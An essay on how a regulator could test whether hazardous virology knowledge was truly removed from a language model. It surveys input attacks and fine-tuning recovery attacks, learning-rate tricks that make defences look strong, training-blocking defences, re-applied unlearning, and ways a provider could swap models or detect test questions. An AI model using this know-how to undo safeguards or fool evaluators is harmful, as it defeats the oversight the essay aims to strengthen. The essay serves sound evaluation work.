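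Their results support this fairly well. For each model, they compared the better of two kinds of fine-tuning with the best of the five input attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. They then used an input attack from the UK AI Security Institute that only the co-authors affiliated with the institute knew. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

If fine-tuning brings back very little, prompts will therefore probably bring back very little too, though the five exceptions and the one exception show that this isn't guaranteed. When fine-tuning brings back a lot, it is much weaker evidence that prompts will too. Fine-tuning recovered 91% from the rerouted model, while the best prompt recovered 5%, so a provider that keeps its weights secure could fairly object that fine-tuning exaggerates the danger from its product.

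Running more input attacks may add less than expected. The success rates of the five input attacks were closely correlated across the models, at between 0.78 and 0.97, which suggests that they exploit similar weaknesses. Che and colleagues also tried to predict the success of the most successful input attack from the results of four other attacks. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 when all four were input attacks and 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks.

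All 65 models came from one small model, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that other models may behave differently. The models that the AI Office would evaluate for systemic risk are far larger. The predictions also transferred poorly to the AI Security Institute's own biology questions, because success at tampering on WMDP-Bio was a weak predictor of the models' results on those questions.

### The case for testing through an API

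When the filters and refusals are on, API testing has the advantage of measuring the product that people use. Tests on a fine-tuned copy can't show whether the provider's filter catches a virology question.

Testing through an API is also easy to organise. An official can start sending questions on the day the provider opens an account, whereas fine-tuning requires someone to hand over or host the weights and keep them secure. The AI Office could repeat the same questions whenever the provider updates the model. Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks did take less computing, however, with a handful of training steps against thousands of runs of the model for GCG.

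An API test can also show that the provider failed to remove the knowledge. If the model writes out correct answers to hard virology questions that the prompt did not give away, and a reference model can't, the AI Office doesn't need to fine-tune the model. It would make sense to try this before asking for the weights.

### Signs of unlearning in the model's replies

Some recent studies look for traces of the unlearning itself. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell unlearned models from originals by their outputs. They report over 90% accuracy even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten subject, and found larger models easier to detect. Their conference poster shows that the traces are clearer in the model's internal activity than in its text, so a plain API gives a weaker signal.

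A model's replies can also reveal what its provider tried to remove. Au and colleagues tested models that had learned to refuse questions about certain people or companies, searching for the names and question types that set off unusual refusals. Using only text, they identified the forgotten names every time and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions. They needed questions that the provider had not targeted, and the method depends on refusals, so it may not work on a model that produces gibberish instead. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, identified forgotten examples with up to 99% accuracy in tests on 258 models, though their method also uses gradients.

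The AI Office could use such methods to check a provider's account. If the provider says that it filtered the training data but the model's replies show signs of unlearning, the Office could ask it to explain the discrepancy. But the Office could not tell from those signs whether the knowledge is gone or whether one step of fine-tuning would restore it.

API access to the pre-removal version as well would let the tester see which answers changed, and by how much. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack that extracts removed data when an API exposes the token scores of the model before and after unlearning. The attack targets exact unlearning, in which the developer retrains the model from scratch without the data. The later model never learned the data, so the extracted text must come at least partly from the earlier model. Such an extraction would therefore not refute a claim that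 the data had been removed.

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) ranks tests of a model's outputs as the weakest level of assurance, because a model can pass them while its internal activity still carries information about the forgotten data. Even methods designed to detect hidden knowledge can miss some of it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a measure of whether a model recognises knowledge that it does not reveal. In a model trained to give wrong answers on purpose, the measure was 0.85 for concealed knowledge, compared with 0.30 for things the model had never known. It also stayed high, at 0.90, in a model treated with representation rerouting. After RMU it fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for unknown material in that model, which the paper interprets as erasure. But tampering recovered 70% of the score that Che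 and colleagues' RMU model had lost. The two experiments used different models, so they do not directly contradict each other, but a low reading on such a measure is not enough to rule out recovery by fine-tuning.

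## How is a recovery test run, and what have such tests found?

In a recovery test, the tester fine-tunes copies of the provider's model and then asks the virology questions again. The result is easy to misread, so the tester must settle most of the design before training starts.

The tester first writes down which topics are covered by the provider's claim, here that the weights no longer hold dual-use virology. The test questions should be hard to answer correctly by guessing, and the pre-removal version should answer them well, because knowledge the model never had can't be removed. The tester then scores the provider's model, its pre-removal version and a reference model on the virology questions and a test of general ability.

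Next, the tester sets a budget and fine-tunes copies of all three models in the same way. The budget covers the amount of text, the number of training steps (adjustments of the weights) in each run, and the number of settings to try. The tester then runs both tests again on every copy. The general test is included because fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that it can no longer answer anything.

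The tester then compares the three models. If only the provider's model improves, that suggests fine-tuning recovered the removed knowledge. If the provider's model and the reference model improve equally, that suggests both learned it afresh. If neither improves, the tester has found no recovery within that budget.

### Recovery or fresh learning

A higher score after fine-tuning may reflect new learning rather than recovered knowledge, and scores can rise even when the training text is wrong. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers to include false information, hoping this would make their filtered models harder to teach. Fine-tuning on the rewritten papers often raised the filtered models' scores instead. Because false papers can't teach correct facts, the researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit patterns in the test questions.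 A tester who saw only the higher score might have reported that a model had recovered knowledge when it had never had much of it.

Earlier studies often counted how many training steps a model needed to relearn the material. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, objected that nobody knows what number of steps separates hidden knowledge from removed knowledge. They instead proposed fine-tuning the model on some of the removed facts and testing it on others.

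Suppose a model has unlearned the founding years of a hundred organisations. The tester fine-tunes it on eighty of those years and asks for the other twenty. The model can't work out the twenty from the eighty. For example, knowing when other organisations were founded doesn't help it decide whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If it now gets most of the twenty right, the answers must still have been in its weights. The method works because unlearning tends to hide all the facts in much the same way, so training that uncovers some of them uncovers others too.

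Deeb and Roger also give an exact definition of removal. Let Y be the correct answer to a question and W the model's weights after unlearning. The answer is gone if

I(W; Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949, the weights would then differ in no predictable way. Nobody can calculate this for billions of weights. A high score on the held-out questions does show that the mutual information is well above zero, but a low score doesn't show that it is zero.

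The second control is to give a reference model the same training. To check one of their sets of facts, Deeb and Roger invented names, gave each a random birth year, and ran the fine-tuning on a model that had never seen these facts. Its best score on the held-out birth years was 31.2%, not far above guessing, so the training facts revealed very little about the held-out ones.

A tester should use both controls. Training and testing on separate facts prevents the training from teaching the answers directly, but practice on multiple-choice questions may still make a model better at taking the test. The reference model shows how large that effect is.

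### How much came back

Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B, a Meta model of the same size as the one Che and colleagues attacked. They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, GradDiff and training on wrong answers. They aimed to remove the years of twentieth-century events, along with the facts needed to answer questions from a broad exam-style test and a reduced version of WMDP. They reduced WMDP because several of its questions rely on the same piece of information, so the training questions could have given away answers to the test questions.

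For each set they fine-tuned on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. They tried six learning rates, kept the one that gave the best result, and averaged over two ways of splitting the questions. They then calculated

recovery rate = score of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / score of the original model after the same fine-tuning

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method and set when unlearning had reduced the model's general ability by no more than 5%.

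The tester needs the pre-removal version to calculate the denominator of this fraction. A held-out score of 55% would be an almost complete recovery for a model that used to score 56%, but only a partial one for a model that used to score 90%. The tester also has to fine-tune the original model in the same way, since practice with the question format may raise its score too.

The fraction somewhat overstates recovery because it doesn't subtract the score expected from guessing. If the original model scores 65%, a model that only guesses already has a recovery rate of 38%. A rate of 88% would then mean that about 80% of the original model's score above guessing had come back.

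Stronger unlearning did not prevent recovery. For the twentieth-century dates, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model's score on the general test fell to 25%. Fine-tuning still brought its score on the dates back to a high level.

The result was different for the invented birthdays, which the researchers first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate below 35%. Facts a model learned recently seem easier to remove than facts from its original training. Experiments on invented material, such as TOFU's fictitious author profiles, may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it would be for virology that a model learned from thousands of papers.

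A tester also needs to know that the test can detect hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger checked this by building a model that certainly had some. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each with its own weights. Deeb and Roger taught the model the birthdays by changing only the first half of the layers, until it scored 98%, and then applied unlearning only to the second half. This left the first half unchanged, so the model still contained the birthdays. The score fell to 35%, and fine-tuning on other birthdays quickly raised it to 83%. The AI Office could try its own test on a similar model before testing the provider's.

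### Filtered models under the same attack

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models, which have 6.9 billion weights each, with models that had unlearning-type safeguards. The main alternative to filtering was representation rerouting, which they call circuit breaking.

In input-only tests the two approaches looked about equally good, so an official with only these results would have had little reason to prefer either. The rerouted models had a small lead on multiple-choice questions but a small deficit when they had to judge each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. Prompts with worked examples were more effective against the filtered models, while automatically generated strings were, on average, more effective against the rerouted ones.

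The researchers then fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of ordinary Wikipedia articles. The rerouted models quickly regained their biology scores, while the filtered models' scores did not change. General articles teach very little about dual-use virology, so the recovery is good evidence that rerouting had left the knowledge in the weights. Fine-tuning on general text is also the easiest version of the test to run safely, because it needs no sensitive text.

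Finally, they fine-tuned the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. They did four runs per model, each of up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which took roughly 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The filtered models resisted relearning the removed knowledge throughout. O'Brien and colleagues put this at more than ten times the resistance of safeguards applied after training, which earlier work had consistently undone within several hundred steps.

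This is the best evidence so far that a removal claim can survive a serious recovery test, but it has limits. Every run used the same learning rate. The models were weak for their size because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP-Bio. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether filtering would hold as well in a much more capable model. One attack on the models' internal activity was also surprisingly effective at raising the filtered models' multiple-choice scores. It failed when the models had to judge each answer separately, so the models may have learned the test format rather than biology.

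Filtered models can still use hazardous text supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding rerouting largely prevents this, because it disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text from any source. But no model withstood fine-tuning combined with hazardous text in the prompt.

How much that matters is debatable. A person who can find the right paper to put in the prompt could also read it, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model probably adds little then. A tester should still report results with and without supplied text separately, since only the results without it are evidence of what the weights contain.

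### How a weak test makes a defence look strong

The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. If it is too low, the model hardly changes within the budget, and if it is too high, the model produces nonsense. The best rate differs from model to model, so a tester who tries only one can easily miss it.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) showed how much this matters in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They fine-tuned nine published models at five learning rates each, the highest thirty times the lowest. Other researchers had made these models by applying different unlearning methods to Llama models with 8 billion weights. Each run ended when the model passed 60% on held-out WMDP-Bio questions, broke down, or reached 510 steps. The table gives average scores and steps over three runs. NPO-SAM and SimNPO are variants of NPO.

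| Model | Score before | At the lowest learning rate | At the highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 20% | 61% after 120 steps | 67% after 20 steps |
| Representation rerouting | 25% | 60% after 300 steps | 64% after 23 steps |
| RMU | 26% | 56% after 510 steps | 65% after 23 steps |
| NPO | 28% | 51% after 510 steps | 63% after 46 steps |
| SimNPO | 34% | 50% after 510 steps | 62% after 30 steps |
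| RepNoise | 33% | 47% after 510 steps | 65% after 33 steps |
| NPO-SAM | 28% | 46% after 510 steps | 65% after 63 steps |
| GradDiff | 23% | 44% after 510 steps | 62% after 50 steps |
| TAR | 29% | 31% after 510 steps | 62% after 66 steps |
| Filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues | 41% | Not tested | 62% after 126 steps |
| Llama without unlearning | 48% | 61% after 93 steps | 61% after 10 steps |

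At the lowest learning rate, 510 steps raised TAR's score by barely two points, so a tester who had used only that rate would have concluded that TAR had removed the knowledge. At the highest rate, the same model's score passed 60% in 66 steps. TAR was also the only method that held up in Che and colleagues' experiment. No unlearning method in the table held up once the learning rate was high enough.

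The training algorithm also matters. Rosati and colleagues found that algorithms that take account of how sharply the error changes made the earlier defences very easy to undo. Deeb and Roger found something similar with RepNoise, a method meant to resist fine-tuning. When they tried more settings than they had for other methods, the RepNoise model did as well as a fine-tuned copy of the original model.

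However, the results in the table don't show how much of each gain was recovery. Rosati and colleagues trained on 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions and tested on 255 others from the same benchmark, without removing questions that shared facts across the two sets. The filtered model had seen very little of the relevant biology, yet it reached 62% after training on roughly 750 questions (about 126 steps of six questions each). Most of that gain must have come from the training questions, through shared facts or learning how the test works. Some of the gains in the nine unlearned models probably came from the same source.

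The unlearned models did get there faster, in 20 to 66 steps, as one would expect if they still held some of the knowledge. But the filtered model is a different, weaker model, so it isn't a clean reference. The controlled test by Deeb and Roger and the WikiText result are stronger evidence that these methods leave knowledge behind. Rosati and colleagues add a warning about the search for settings. Their result also matters to anyone worried about misuse, because an attacker doesn't care whether the model remembered the material or learned it again.

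The number of training steps means little by itself. The filtered model resisted 10,000 steps of training on papers but not 126 steps of training on test questions. The two runs also used different learning rates and different versions of the test, so it is unclear exactly which difference mattered, but a budget has to specify the training material as well as the amount of training.

### Defences that make training fail

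A provider could also pass a recovery test by making its model impossible to train in the usual way. Rosati and colleagues built a defence called SpecDef that does this. It greatly enlarges some of the numbers in a few layers and adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model's answers stay practically the same.

SpecDef disrupts training by greatly increasing the curvature of the error, written L, which measures how abruptly the error changes as the weights change. In the simplest case, the best learning rate is about 1/L. With L so large, the model breaks down at ordinary learning rates, and rates low enough to be stable produce adjustments too small to have any effect.

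Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to the ELM model, which had scored above 60% after 20 fine-tuning steps without SpecDef. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run at every learning rate broke down after about ten steps, with scores of 17% to 20%. The same multiplier also stopped them from fine-tuning a Llama model that had not undergone unlearning.

In the SpecDef tests, a fine-tuning run that breaks down counts as a success for the defence, which is reasonable because an attacker wants a working model. An official who counted it the same way would wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone, although SpecDef removes none. A run that breaks down should therefore be treated as inconclusive.

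A model that merely lacks knowledge can still learn it. So if the reference model learns virology from a set of papers and the provider's model doesn't, something is probably obstructing its training, and the tester should find out what.

A tester who recognises the obstruction can get around it. Rosati and colleagues proved that adding layers spreads out the multiplier α. If k layers share it, each carries only

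α^(1/k)

One experiment used a multiplier of a billion on a single layer. Adding three layers reduced the multiplier to about 180, and the model passed 60% again after 30 steps. The proof covers a broad class of defences that slow down training, and the effort needed to undo them grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

### Newer methods that claim resistance

Some recent unlearning methods have done much better in controlled tests. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, from May 2026, proposes Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). Changes to a model's dominant components, the few directions along which its internal activity varies most from one text to another, are easily reversed. MCU leaves these components out of its calculation, so that unlearning acts mainly on the many directions with little variation.

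The paper gives an approximate formula for how much of a change in one direction T steps of fine-tuning will reverse:

1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

σ² is the amount of variation along that direction and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variation takes a hundred times as many steps to restore. The paper also argues that fine-tuning may never reliably restore directions with little variation, because different training examples change them in different ways and the effects cancel out.

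The experiments follow Deeb and Roger's design, in which a model is fine-tuned on 80% of the questions and tested on the other 20%. The original model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 64.0% on biology questions from WMDP. The best version scored 22.8% after unlearning and only 26.4% after fine-tuning, while its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 65.1% to 64.5%. A model unlearned with another method, RMU, rose from 26.7% to 49.8% on the biology questions after fine-tuning.

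That version combined MCU with two earlier techniques, MLP Breaking and CIR, and most of the resistance seems to come from CIR. MLP Breaking changes the output of certain parts of each layer, and CIR strips out widely shared patterns from each adjustment of the weights. With MLP Breaking alone, the score went back up to 58.8% after fine-tuning. Adding MCU lowered this only to 57.5%, while adding CIR instead lowered it to 29.7%. Using all three gave 26.4%.

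The paper also describes a stronger attack in which the tester has the original model and trains the unlearned model to imitate the original's internal activity. The best version reached 28.0%, whereas a model treated with gradient ascent returned to 64.7%. A tester can therefore use the original model to guide the attack as well as for comparison.

These results come from only 144 biology questions, about 29 of which were used for testing, so the difference between 26.4% and 29.7% is about one question. The score after fine-tuning also depended on how many dominant directions MCU left out. It was 36.7% with two and 24.3% with four. Results on two other model families went in the same direction, which makes it less likely that the main finding is due to chance.

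The larger doubt is whether the attack was strong enough. The paper describes 100 passes through the training questions but no search over learning rates, and TAR looked just as resistant when it was attacked at the wrong rate. Rosati and colleagues tested neither CIR, whose developers had not published a model, nor MCU, which came out after their study. If a provider relied on a method of this kind, the AI Office would have good reason both to take the claim seriously and to run its own search over learning rates.

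### What a pass means

A model that passes has resisted the attacks the tester tried, up to the budget the tester set. Deeb and Roger say their test can't guarantee that knowledge has been removed. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on some facts might not uncover the others, even though they were still there. O'Brien and colleagues likewise say that their attacks, like prompts, give only a lower bound on what a model could do.

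A failed test can be much more conclusive. If the training facts don't overlap with the test questions and the reference model's score stays low, a large rise in the provider's model's score shows that some of the knowledge was still in the weights.

A pass also covers only the kind of knowledge that the questions test. The design with separate facts works for dates or the properties of a virus. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that it doesn't work for a skill such as programming, because a skill can't be split into independent pieces so that a model is trained on only some of them. Knowing how to fix a failed laboratory procedure may be closer to a skill than to a list of facts, so a pass on factual questions would be weak evidence about whether it can be recovered.

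Shankar and colleagues set a stricter standard for hazardous knowledge. They argue that true forgetting is the minimum meaningful defence, and that current benchmarks do not certify that removed material can't be relearned. No recovery test could clear a model by that standard. A regulator can still use a pass if the tester also reports what resources an attacker would need to recover more than the test did.

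By that measure, even the largest budget described here is modest. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run several thousand more at very little extra cost. They expect good training text to be the greater obstacle. Making the WMDP questions and the accompanying data cost more than $200,000, and collecting truly hazardous material might take still more expertise. A useful test report would therefore list the training text, computing and skill used, as well as the number of steps.

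The fine-tuning budget should depend on who could get hold of the weights. If a provider publishes them, it can't take them back, and attackers can keep trying for years with better methods than the tester had. Passing a test of a few hundred fine-tuning steps would therefore be weak support for publishing a model. If the weights stay on secure servers, the same result could be reasonable evidence about the product, because prompts rarely recover more knowledge than fine-tuning does.

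## Would a fine-tuning service run by the provider be enough?

A recovery test has to change the model's weights, but the tester doesn't need to hold them. With a fine-tuning service, the AI Office could upload its training questions, the provider could train the model on its own servers, and the Office could then ask the trained model the test questions. The weights would stay secret, so the provider would have less reason to object. But the Office would see only the questions it submitted and the model's answers, and it would have to rely on the provider for everything in between.

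### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access for outside evaluators. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and "unfiltered fine-tuning", which means training the model on data the evaluator chooses. With white-box access, the evaluator can also read and change all of the model's internal activity and fine-tune with a custom loss function. The loss is the quantity that training minimises, so an evaluator who chooses it sets the goal of the training.

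| Access | What the evaluator can do | Parts of a recovery test this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Query the model, and also earlier versions or versions without refusals if the provider offers them | Scoring the provider's model and its pre-removal version before fine-tuning |
| Grey-box | Fine-tune on chosen data, and read token probabilities and some internal activity | The basic test: fine-tuning on some facts or on ordinary text, then asking about other facts |
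| White-box | Fine-tune with a custom loss, and read and change all internal activity | Also training the model to imitate its pre-removal version's internal activity, and altering that activity while the model runs |

These levels depend on what the evaluator can do, wherever the weights are stored. Charnock and colleagues note that a provider can offer even white-box tools through an API while keeping the weights on its servers. An ordinary fine-tuning service is grey-box at most, and one that rejects some of the evaluator's data gives less than grey-box access.

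AI companies have offered fine-tuning on custom data before. But according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model by January 2026. They conclude that the leading companies could provide grey-box access today. They were writing about evaluations that providers arrange under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, but the AI Office would need the same tools to run a recovery test.

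The AI Office probably couldn't get access to OpenAI's fine-tuning service by signing up as a customer. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the service closed to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new training runs from 6 January 2027. OpenAI would have to reopen the service for the Office or give it access to internal tools. Google still documents a tuning service for its Gemini models, and the settings it offers give a good idea of what such services restrict.

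### How a service can produce a false pass

Most limits on a fine-tuning service make recovery harder but can't add knowledge to the model, so a clear recovery is still evidence that the knowledge was in the model. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the service may have been too restricted to bring the knowledge back.

A provider's service may also limit the data a tester can use. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, customers of its service must supply prompts and the replies they want. This suits Deeb and Roger's method, which trains on questions and answers, but O'Brien and colleagues trained on continuous text, which a tester would have to rearrange into prompts and replies. Providers may also screen the data. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) mentions defences that remove problematic examples or add safety examples, so the model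 may not receive the training the tester intended.

The tester may also have little control over the amount of training. For supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI lets the customer set the number of examples per step (the batch size), the number of passes through the data (epochs) and a multiplier for the learning rate. The number of steps is then

steps = examples × epochs / batch size

Three epochs on Deeb and Roger's 628 training questions, with a batch size of eight, take about 236 steps. That would be enough to undo many unlearning methods, but far too few to repeat O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step test of data filtering. A service may also discard useful results. OpenAI saves a usable copy of the model after each epoch but keeps only the last three. If a model recovers the test facts in the second epoch of ten, then loses them as it memorises the training facts, the tester never sees the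 recovery.

A tester who sets a learning-rate multiplier may not know the actual learning rate, which is the multiplier times a default that the provider chooses. If the service capped the rate too low, a method like TAR could appear to have removed the knowledge, as happened at the lowest rate in Rosati and colleagues' experiment. Together AI, which hosts models for customers, publishes limits on the learning rate and batch size for each model.

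Many services don't train all of the model's weights. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the service computes

W′ = W + B · A

and trains only B and A, two much narrower tables whose shared dimension r is called the rank. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. An add-on of rank 8 has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Google Cloud offers "adapter sizes" of 1, 2, 4 and 8 for Gemini, which are probably ranks. For models with public weights it also offers full fine-tuning, which has "higher quality potential" according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*.

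An add-on of rank 8 can change each table in only eight independent directions, so it can't fully reverse unlearning that changed the table in many more. A partial reversal could be enough to bring the answers back, but a tester who finds no recovery with a small add-on should repeat the run, training all the weights, before concluding anything about the model.

The provider also decides which version to train. OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning lists only models from the GPT-4.1 family, which date from April 2025, although the company already recommends GPT-5.6 models as replacements for many older ones. A test on GPT-4.1 would provide no evidence about whether hazardous knowledge can be recovered from GPT-5.6. If the provider mistakenly trained the version from before the removal, the virology answers would appear even if unlearning had worked, and the test would wrongly count it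 as a failure.

Time can also be a limit. Suppose the AI Office fine-tunes three models (the provider's model, the pre-removal version and a reference model) at five learning rates, with three runs at each rate. That makes 45 runs. If each takes 17 hours, as O'Brien and colleagues' long runs did, and the service handles one at a time, the test takes about 32 days. Charnock and colleagues report that the Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got less than a week.

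Finally, the provider can block a model after fine-tuning. OpenAI checks each fine-tuned model in 13 categories of harmful behaviour, such as instructions for illegal acts, and blocks the model if too many of its answers fail. This is sensible for customers, but in a recovery test it could block the very models that had regained dangerous knowledge. The AI Office could then score only the models that had not.

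### Putting the unlearning back after fine-tuning

A provider can also repeat the unlearning. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, tested this on Zephyr-7B, the model Li and colleagues had used for CUT. They compared three unlearned versions, made with RMU, ELM and their own method, K-FADE. K-FADE looks for the change in the weights that most worsens the model's predictions on the forget set while altering its behaviour on the retain set as little as possible.

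Before fine-tuning, unlearning looked successful in all three versions. They scored between 29.8% and 30.4% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 64.3% for the original model, and lost less than two percentage points on a test of general knowledge.

McKinney and colleagues then fine-tuned all the weights of each version for 200 steps, with eight passages per step, separately on Wikipedia articles from WikiText, harmless biology papers, and a small part of the forget set. Nearly all of the lost WMDP-Bio performance returned. WikiText alone restored the RMU and ELM versions to their original scores. The K-FADE version recovered least after training on WikiText, but training on the biology papers reversed its unlearning too. As in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, recovery after training on general text is good evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights.

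The next step was to put the unlearning back. Unlearning changes every affected weight by some amount, and the provider can store these changes. Write θ for the weights of the pre-removal version, u for the stored change, and f for the change that fine-tuning makes. Then

unlearned model = θ + u

after fine-tuning = θ + u + f

after re-applying the change = θ + u + f + u = θ + 2u + f

The last line takes one addition per weight and no further training. It lowered the WMDP-Bio scores again, even for models that had trained directly on part of the forget set. K-FADE's stored change worked considerably better than those from RMU and ELM.

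K-FADE could be a real safeguard for a company that keeps its weights secret. The company can let customers fine-tune a model, add the stored change to each finished model, and only then let the customer use it. McKinney and colleagues propose K-FADE for this purpose. Their evidence is limited to one model with 7 billion weights and a multiple-choice test, and they offer no formal guarantee, so a provider would still have to test how well it withstands determined attackers. They also say that K-FADE doesn't protect a model once attackers have its weights.

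The same procedure would defeat the purpose of the AI Office's test. Suppose the Office uses such a service to fine-tune the provider's model. The model regains the virology during training, but the provider's software adds u, and the Office measures a score near 30%. It would probably conclude that the weights no longer hold the knowledge, even though the fine-tuning had just recovered it. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because the provider may treat every customer's model this way and not think to mention it.

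The low score would still be useful evidence about the product, including what customers can get out of it by fine-tuning, but not about what a thief who copied the weights could recover.

### Checking that the service can reveal hidden knowledge

The AI Office can detect re-application by sending the pre-removal version through the same service with harmless text. That version still contains the virology knowledge, and a little training on Wikipedia should leave its score roughly unchanged. If the service adds the stored change afterwards, the result is θ + f + u, which is the unlearned model (θ + u) plus a small adjustment from fine-tuning (f). For Zephyr-7B, the score would drop from about 64% to about 30%, and the provider would have to explain why.

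If the pre-removal version no longer exists, the Office can fine-tune the provider's model on some of the public WMDP-Bio questions and then ask it the same questions. A model that merely lacks knowledge can learn answers this way, as the filtered model did in Rosati and colleagues' experiment. If the provider's model can't answer questions it was just trained on, either something is suppressing the answers or the training hasn't worked.

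The Office also needs to know whether the service's fine-tuning is strong enough to recover hidden knowledge. It can test this with harmless facts, such as the invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger hid in a model. The provider would hide a set of these in a copy of its model, using a method that fine-tuning is known to reverse. The Office would then fine-tune the copy on some of the birthdays and ask it for the others. If it can't give them, the learning rate, the number of steps or the size of the add-on is probably inadequate, and a pass on virology under the same settings would be weak evidence that the knowledge was removed.

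However, this control wouldn't reliably detect re-application. The stored change targets virology, so adding it could leave the birthdays untouched. The Office would see the model recover the birthdays but not the virology, and might take that as proof of removal. It therefore also needs the run with the pre-removal version.

All of these checks work best alongside a full account from the provider. It should list the model version the provider trained, the examples, learning rate and training algorithm it actually used, the weights it adjusted and the number of steps. It should also include anything the provider added to the weights afterwards, and any filter or hidden instruction that was active when the Office asked its questions. The implementing regulation bans constraints that "materially impede" an evaluation, but the Office can object only to constraints it knows about.

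A provider could still cheat by treating the control runs differently from the real one, because it does the training and can tell them apart.

### Is it the same model?

The AI Office has to confirm that the service fine-tuned the same model the public uses, and that the model the Office questions afterwards is the fine-tuned one. Otherwise, the test can't show whether fine-tuning recovers the hazardous knowledge from the public model.

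Paying customers face a similar problem, because a company could secretly serve a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests ways to detect this. Earlier classifiers could tell different models apart by their text about 98% of the time, but in the paper's tests such classifiers did no better than guessing at telling a model from a compressed copy of itself. A statistical comparison of replies also failed when only 20% of them came from the compressed copy.

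An unlearned model may be similarly hard to tell apart from the original on ordinary prompts. McKinney and colleagues measured how far each unlearned model's word-by-word predictions had moved from the original's on everyday instructions. The average difference was 0.029 for K-FADE and 0.067 for ELM, where zero means identical predictions. The differences are much larger on virology, but a provider could recognise virology questions as a test. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest company could detect known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. A provider being tested by the AI Office could instead send them to a model with less knowledge.

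Token probabilities give a stronger signal because they are very sensitive to the weights. Cai and colleagues compare them with those from a trusted copy of the model, but the Office wouldn't have a trusted copy of a secret model. It could instead give the same prompts to the provider's product and to the model in the fine-tuning service, before any training, and compare their token probabilities. The same model gives slightly different probabilities on different hardware and software, so the Office would have to allow for small differences.

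*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a newer method that works from text alone. Legitimate changes to settings tend to shift a whole batch of replies, whereas a substitute model adds individual replies that remain unlikely under the claimed model. The method can detect substitution with relatively few queries, even when only a small share of replies comes from the substitute. But judging which replies are unlikely seems to require access to the claimed model, so the Office would again depend on the provider.

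### Proof from secure hardware

Secure hardware could reduce this dependence. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory even the computer's operator can't read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains remote attestation, in which such a processor produces a signed report for an outsider. The report contains a hash, a short fingerprint of the software loaded into the isolated area. Any change to the software would change the hash.

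The same idea works for a model's weights. In the scheme from *Attestable Audits* (2025), the isolated area calculates the hash of the model it receives and stops if it doesn't match the expected one. Otherwise, it runs the test and releases only the overall result. The AI Office could use this to score a model on WMDP-Bio without seeing the weights. If the provider's public product also ran on such hardware, the Office could check that its model had the same hash as the one tested. Cai and colleagues found that running a model this way caused a fairly small slowdown. An 8-billion-weight Llama model produced about 3% less text per second when serving 64 requests at once, and 15% less when serving one.

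Training is harder because it needs more memory than these isolated areas usually have. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, AFTUNE, that gets around this by checking samples of the work afterwards. It divides a training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few steps. The provider trains on ordinary chips and records the numbers that pass between blocks. It must send hashes of these numbers to the client before it learns which blocks will be checked. The client then picks some blocks, and a secure processor on the provider's side recalculates them and compares the results. The weights never leave the provider.

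If the provider tampered with k blocks and the client checks a fraction π of all blocks, the chance of catching at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − π)^k

Cheating that affects many blocks is therefore easy to catch. For Llama-3.1-8B, Jin and colleagues calculated that if a provider skipped half the training steps, checking 5% of the blocks would reveal it 99.3% of the time. Altering a tenth of the weights at a single step is much harder to catch. Even checking half the blocks would reveal it only 50% of the time, or 75% with smaller blocks.

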